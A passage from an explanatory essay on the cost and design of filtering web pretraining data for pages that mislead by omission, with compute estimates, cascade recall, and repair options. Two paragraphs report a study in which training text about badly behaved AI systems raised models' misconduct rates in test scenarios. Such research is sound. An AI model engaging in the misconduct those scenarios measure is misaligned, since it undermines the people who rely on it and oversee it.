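But the evidence came from PolitiFact's explanations of its verdicts. One half-true claim was that the Florida politician Rick Scott had cut education to pay for tax breaks for powerful corporations. The evidence for it begins, "However, the ad exaggerates", which nearly gives the classifier the answer. The tests therefore show that a model can often correct a claim after a fact-checker has explained what is wrong with it.

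Filling in blanks also works better for correcting a wrong word than for adding a missing fact. The seller's page needs another sentence saying that 181 of 200 untreated patients also recovered within a week. The trial report that a fact-checking program would retrieve already contains this information.

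## What the methods cost on a web-sized corpus, and what they buy

Comparing one remedy page with one trial report costs a few cents at most, but a developer would have to repeat the comparison for billions of pages. The same money could pay for other improvements to the corpus.

### What developers spend on scoring

Developers measure the computing time used for scoring in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs language models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports the GPU-hours used to select FineWeb-Edu, and *Gaperon* reports the GPU-hours used to score its English pages. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter classifier that scored educational pages for several qualities, including factual accuracy.

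| Project | Text scored | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 | 0.4, at 1,000 tokens each |
| *Gaperon* | 6.5 billion documents | 2,800 | 0.4 |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 23.6 billion documents | 90,000 | 3.8 |
| *Edu-QuRating* | 322 million documents | 2,300 | 7.1 |

The projects used different chips, so the comparison is rough. Model size also explains only part of the compute required. The small classifier in *Essential-Web v1.0* was 50 times as fast as the large model it imitated, but its smaller size accounted for only a 3.6-fold speedup. The rest came from shortening its output from 791 tokens to 51 and removing the instructions from its input. A model that compares a page with a reference would lose some of this speedup, because its input is longer and it may have to describe what is missing.

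According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over Yandex's whole corpus to find pages rich in facts would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. A classifier with half a billion parameters did about as well in tests, but it rejected valuable pages that the larger one ranked highly. The engineers therefore built a cascade in which a very small classifier running on ordinary processors removed some pages, the half-billion model removed more, and the 8-billion model ran on only the remaining 5% or so. This kept about 95% of the relevant pages and cut the computation more than tenfold.

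Checking a claim against evidence takes much longer than scoring a page. In a 2025 fact-checking contest based on the AVeriTeC dataset, systems had to verify each claim in under a minute (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The leaderboard in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) lists times of 7 to 54 seconds, and the slowest system won. Even at 7 seconds each, checking one claim from each of 10 billion pages would take 19 million machine-hours.

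Some developers report prices instead. *CoVer* (2026), a system that resolves conflicting evidence, cost an average of $0.0059 per request to the model. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), which describes an entry in a contest on claims with images, reports $0.013 per claim for the model and another $0.003 for an image search. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent with web search check whole articles, which cost about $0.17 to $0.20 each. The searches accounted for roughly two thirds of that.

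For 10 billion pages, one request per page at CoVer's price would cost $59 million, and one agent check per page would cost at least $1.7 billion. A developer with its own models and search index could pay much less than these retail prices.

### A worked calculation

To estimate the cost on a developer's own machines, suppose that a corpus has 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 10¹³ tokens. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads. A classifier with 0.1 billion parameters therefore needs

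2 × 10⁸ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²¹ operations

and one with 8 billion parameters needs 80 times as many, 1.6 × 10²³.

LCV, the system that writes down what each sentence of a post omits, can require much more computation. *Latent Causal Void* sets limits of 10 sentences per post and three news items, so each post needs up to 30 calls to an 8-billion-parameter model. Each call uses up to 304 tokens, excluding the instructions: 32 from the sentence, 256 from the news item and 16 of output. At these limits, LCV would process 9,120 tokens per document, which would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the corpus.

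Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because the model also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. The table assumes a chip that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

| Task | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score every page with a 0.1-billion classifier | 2 × 10²¹ | 2,800 |
| Score every page with an 8-billion classifier | 1.6 × 10²³ | 220,000 |
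| Train an 8-billion model on the corpus | 4.8 × 10²³ | 670,000 |
| Run LCV's procedure on every page | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 2 million |

Looking for omissions this way would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, about three times as much as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same pages. A company that trains much larger models could afford that, but few academic groups could.

The assumptions seem reasonable. They give an estimate of 33,000 GPU-hours for running the half-billion-parameter classifier on the 24 trillion tokens of *Essential-Web v1.0*. The actual run took 90,000 GPU-hours because the model wrote out its labels token by token. The developers measured the speed of a version that produced the labels directly, and at that speed the run would have taken about 35,000 GPU-hours.

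LCV's test posts were so short that they needed only about four calls each. A 1,000-token web page might have 40 sentences, so a limit of 10 would leave most of it unexamined. Removing the limit would quadruple the compute, to about 12 times what training the model takes.

A developer could also greatly reduce the computation. LCV's model processes each news item again for every sentence in the post. If the news item came first in the prompt, the program could keep the model's intermediate results and reuse them for all 10 sentences. The model would then process about 2,200 new tokens per page instead of 9,120, and the total would fall to 3.5 × 10²³ operations, fewer than the training run required. LCV already stores its finished phrases, but that helps only when the same sentence and news item appear together again.

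### Finding pages to compare

This calculation leaves out the search for related pages. Comparing every pair among 10 billion pages would require about 5 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. In *Hidden relationships in a document-derived property graph* (2026), comparing all pairs took about four hours for a million chunks of text and 17 days for 10 million. At the same speed, 10 billion chunks would take about 46,000 years.

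Many chips working in parallel could shorten this a lot. If each page has a vector of 1,024 numbers, comparing two vectors takes about 2,000 operations, so comparing all pairs would take about 10²³, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter classifier needs. But comparing vectors only measures how similar the pages are. An 8-billion-parameter model that read every pair to look for omissions would need about 1.6 × 10³³ operations, a billion times as many as LCV's procedure.

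Nearest-neighbour search avoids most of these comparisons. *InstructRetro* (2023) describes an index of a whole pretraining corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. The developers cut the text into 19 billion chunks of 64 tokens and used BERT to convert each chunk into a vector, which took 3,054 GPU-hours. They then compressed every vector to 64 bits and sorted the vectors into about four million clusters, so that a search examines only the clusters nearest to the query. Adding the vectors to the index took about 192 hours on ordinary processors. Searches run in large batches took an average of 4 milliseconds per query.

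At those rates, converting the 10-trillion-token corpus would take about 25,000 GPU-hours. One search per page would take another 11,000 hours on a single server, if a larger index were no slower. *UBASE* (2026) describes a larger index at ByteDance, with 22.36 billion vectors on 180 servers. It took only slightly longer to build than a 120-million-vector index on one server, because each server built its own part.

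The search therefore takes little compute compared with having a model read what it returns. Because it is approximate, it will miss some neighbours. It will also miss facts the page leaves out if they share few words with the page.

A developer can reuse the vectors. *Unlocking Latent Value* describes calculating them once for tens of billions of documents and training a small network to predict labels from them, so that trying a new filter takes hours instead of days. But these vectors represent only the first 512 tokens of each document. Accuracy fell by 2.1% for a label about timeliness, which usually shows in the opening paragraphs, and by 17.4% for one about the type of document. A recovery rate given near the end of a long trial report might not affect the report's vector.

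Clustering reduces the computation further. If the 10 billion pages formed groups of 10, there would be a billion groups with 45 pairs each, or 4.5 × 10¹⁰ pairs. A model that read each group in one pass would still read every page only once. By the simple rule, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 1.6 × 10²³ operations, the same as for scoring the pages one at a time, although long inputs need somewhat more than this estimate. At the Slovene system's price of about a cent per event, a billion groups would cost around $10 million. Neither computation nor price is therefore a good reason to score grouped pages separately.

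Comparing only a sample of pages and training a small classifier to predict the results for the rest would take even less compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* did this with similarity to test questions, because comparing every document with more than 14,000 questions was considered prohibitive. A classifier can predict similarity from the page alone because a page about chemistry contains words about chemistry. A classifier trained on a comparison program's findings about omission would still receive only the page, without the trial report, so the two-worlds argument would apply to it in full.

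### Why a cascade suits this task badly

Yandex's cascade saved a lot of money because pages rich in facts are usually easy to recognise. Even a very small classifier can distinguish an encyclopaedia article from a shop's product list. When a cascade is used to find omissions, its first stage sees only the page itself, so it can pass on only pages that look suspicious. A page about a remedy written in flat prose will probably never reach the stage that retrieves the trial report.

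The recall of the whole system is a product:

overall recall = share of misleading pages passed on × share for which the search finds the missing fact × share the model then recognises

Suppose that 100,000 of 1 million pages mislead by omission, 30,000 in an excited style and 70,000 in a calm one. The developer can afford to send 50,000 pages to the costly stage, or 5%, the same share as at Yandex. The search finds the missing fact for half of the misleading pages it receives, and the model then recognises 76% of those, the rate for the largest model tested on news previews. The costly stage therefore catches 38% of the misleading pages that reach it.

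The developer could choose the 50,000 pages in several ways:

- **At random.** One in ten of them misleads.
- **By style.** The first stage passes on half of the excited misleading pages and 2% of the calm ones, and fair pages that look suspicious fill the remaining places.
- **By topic.** Health pages make up 5% of the corpus and 30% of them mislead, in the usual mix of styles. A topic classifier passes on 97% of them.
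- **By group size.** The developer chooses pages with many others on the same subject. One in ten misleads, but the search finds the missing fact for 90% of these instead of half.

| Choice of pages | Misleading pages passed on | Caught | Share of all misleading pages | Share of calm ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5,000 | 1,900 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| By style | 16,400 | 6,200 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
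| By topic | 14,550 | 5,500 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| By group size | 5,000 | 3,400 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

Choosing pages by style catches the most misleading ones overall but does worse than chance on those written calmly. The misleading pages left after filtering would also be harder to recognise, because most of the excitedly written ones would be gone.

Choosing by topic catches nearly as many pages, and within health it catches 37%. This assumes that a classifier can recognise the topic, which is realistic. The small classifier in *Essential-Web v1.0* found mathematics pages almost as reliably as the large model, and its subject labels recovered 97.1% of pages from trusted programming sites while keeping 7.6% of the corpus. Health may be harder to separate from other topics, since a cold remedy can appear in a recipe or a travel blog. Choosing by topic also leaves the rest of the corpus unchecked,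 including the articles on crime figures and city budgets.

Choosing pages by group size makes better use of each reading than choosing at random, because a comparison is more likely to succeed. But it excludes the page about a little-known remedy, since that page has few counterparts. A developer could consider both group size and topic, selecting health pages that have at least one independent counterpart.

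A page's source is another possible criterion, and it adds information the text lacks. The same sentence about 180 recoveries could appear on a seller's site and a hospital's, and only the seller has a reason to hide the comparison. A developer could check a sample from each site and send on every page from the worst ones. At 17 cents per page, checking 100 pages from each of 10,000 sites would cost about $170,000. This would miss the blogger who copied the leaflet in good faith, unless the blog was sampled and had many such pages.

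Any of these criteria keeps the amount of computation manageable. Running LCV's procedure on 5% of the corpus would take about 7 × 10²² operations, less than half as many as the 8-billion-parameter classifier needs for the whole corpus. The low recall in the example comes mostly from the pages that never reach LCV's procedure.

A developer can estimate how many misleading pages a cascade misses by running the costly stage on a random sample of the rejected pages. When the first stage chooses by style, it rejects 950,000 pages, of which 83,600 mislead. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 880 misleading pages, and the costly stage would catch about 330 of them. After people removed the false alarms, the developer could scale up that count to estimate that the costly stage would have caught about 32,000 misleading pages among all those rejected, five times as many as it actually caught. The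 check would add a fifth to the expense of the costly stage. It would still not count omissions that the search or the model misses, which only people who know the omitted facts could identify.

### The corpus as its own reference

All these estimates depend on how often the search finds the missing fact. The corpus itself is the easiest place to search, since the developer already has it. *InstructRetro* shows that indexing such a corpus is practical, but it does not show that the corpus contains the facts a developer needs.

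Yandex's engineers looked into a similar problem when their models failed to answer factual questions. They searched the web for pages that helped with the questions, confirmed in training experiments that adding such pages improved the scores, and then checked whether the pages were in their corpus. Of the top five useful pages for each question, 35% had passed the final selection. Another 24% were in the raw corpus but a filter had discarded them, and 41% had never been in the raw corpus.

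A developer who filters the corpus before searching it would have 35% of these pages, compared with 59% for one who searches the raw corpus. Building the index before filtering is an easy improvement. It may matter even more for omissions, because a drug trial's registry entry is mostly form fields, and a filter that rewards fluent prose could well reject it.

These percentages don't show how many omitted facts a corpus would contain. Yandex counted pages that answer ordinary factual questions, and several pages can give the same answer. If each of five pages had an independent 59% chance of being in the raw corpus, the corpus would have an almost 99% chance of containing at least one. But the untreated patients' recovery rate might appear only in the trial report, and then the chance would be 59% at best. Facts that sellers prefer to leave out probably appear on fewer pages than the capital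 cities and birthdays in a general knowledge test.

Yandex later doubled the size of its raw corpus. To find omissions, a developer could index trial registries, regulators' files and archives of corrections as reference material to search, without adding them to the training data. This would help most in health, where such collections exist, and least for local news.

### Whether the model will meet the omitted facts anyway

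A person who reads only the remedy page is misled, but a model also trains on the trial report if the corpus contains it, and could combine the two. On this view, a developer should make sure the corpus contains the omitted facts and needn't look for the pages that omit them.

Yandex's experience suggests that having a fact in the corpus isn't enough for a model to learn it. When its engineers added their factual pages to a much larger corpus, long training runs did not bring the expected gains on factual tests and sometimes led to lower scores than shorter runs. They concluded that each useful fact had become a smaller share of the text. Repeating the data didn't solve the problem, but having a language model restate the facts in new forms helped. In a small experiment, a model trained on repeated encyclopaedia pages scored 59.5%, and adding rewrites and question-and-answer pairs to them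 raised the score by 6.9 percentage points.

Suppose the trial report is the only page that gives the untreated patients' recovery rate, while 500 other pages give only the treated patients' rate. Removing duplicates would leave most of the 500 if each writer worded the claim differently. Those pages would then help the model learn the treated patients' rate in much the same way as Yandex's rewrites. The model might also learn the untreated patients' rate from the report, but it would have far fewer examples to learn from.

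Tice and colleagues provide some evidence that a small amount of one-sided text can outweigh the rest of a corpus. The documents about well-behaved AI systems that reduced misconduct so much were only about 1% of the training text, and the corpus still included ordinary web discussion of AI. A similar amount of text about badly behaved systems had a weaker effect, raising the rate of misconduct from 45% to 51% on scenarios the documents covered and leaving it at 40% on the others.

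After later training, the model exposed early to text about badly behaved systems chose misconduct less often than the baseline model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct, though they also found that some ways of adding such text caused lasting increases in misconduct. They used an unusually high number of one-sided documents, averaging nearly 3,000 per scenario. Few cold remedies have that many pages written about them, and a model may not learn conduct in the same way it learns facts about tablets.

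### Removing text or adding it

Tice and colleagues also trained a model on a corpus with discussion of AI filtered out and the positive documents added. It did about as well as the model that got the positive documents without filtering, although filtering alone did reduce misconduct. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. Adding positive documents only in the last tenth of training brought most of the benefit, so a developer could do this to an existing model without starting again.

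The experiment's filter looked for words on the page, such as the names of AI systems. A filter for misleading omissions seems unlikely to do better, because it would miss many of its targets and remove some fair pages by mistake. However, the experiment was about conduct. Examples of an assistant telling the truth in one situation can affect what a model does in another, but the model can't learn from them how many untreated patients recovered.

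The better method therefore depends on the aim. A developer who wants a model that discloses unfavourable facts could add documents whose writers do so, for example by giving both recovery rates when they describe a trial. This doesn't require finding any misleading pages. A developer who wants the model to have correct beliefs about particular remedies needs the omitted facts themselves. Filtering wouldn't supply them, but removing the 500 one-sided pages would stop those pages from outweighing the trial report.

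Discarding pages also removes useful text, and this loss may matter more for larger models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that small training runs did best on the top 3% of the data, while large ones benefited from the top 30%. The data was ranked by similarity to test questions, so these percentages don't apply to filtering pages for missing context. But if larger models need more varied text, a developer has more reason to repair a page than to delete it. The remedy page, for example, contains a correct figure for the treated patients.

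One repair is to add the missing fact. Once a program has retrieved the trial report and recognised the omission, writing another sentence takes almost no extra compute. Rewriting whole pages takes a lot of compute, so Yandex could do it for only about 30% of its factual web pages.

Added sentences also need varied wording. Yandex's engineers noticed that synthetic answers about people's ages always included a birth date, and warned that a model could learn to treat the date as required. If thousands of pages ended with the same remark about untreated patients, a model might learn to attach it to every medical claim, including ones where it isn't true.

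Another option is to leave the page unchanged and give the model related text during training. *InstructRetro* did this with the neighbours its search returned, though to build a better language model, not to correct misleading pages. This increased the computing for that stage of training by 27 to 37%, depending on model size. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example, an increase of about a third would add 1.6 × 10²³ operations, about as many as running the 8-billion classifier once.

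But the nearest neighbours of the remedy page would often be other copies of the leaflet, so a developer would need to choose neighbours that add information. A model trained with context can also learn to rely on it too much. After Yandex trained a model on questions whose answers were always in the accompanying documents, irrelevant documents lowered its scores on factual questions by 30 to 40%. Including examples with irrelevant documents in the training data reduced the drop to 10%.

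The cheapest alternative is to label sources. A developer could begin each document with a line such as "From the website of the company that sells these tablets". Ten extra tokens on a page of 1,000 would add about 1% to the cost of training, and nobody would have to find the trial report. The model could learn from the rest of the corpus that sellers tend to publish favourable results, and treat the page accordingly. But it would still not learn how the untreated patients did, and the label "personal blog" would give little warning that a post was copied from a leaflet. A wrong label could also lead the model to give a misleading page more weight.

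A developer could compare these options by training one model on the pages as they are, one without the misleading pages, one with source labels and one with the missing facts added. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text, and each model took roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. Four such models would take 80,000 GPU-hours, less than half of Yandex's estimate for running its large classifier over the whole corpus once. The developer would also need a set of pages whose omissions people had already identified, and the trial auditors found that identifying omissions is slow.
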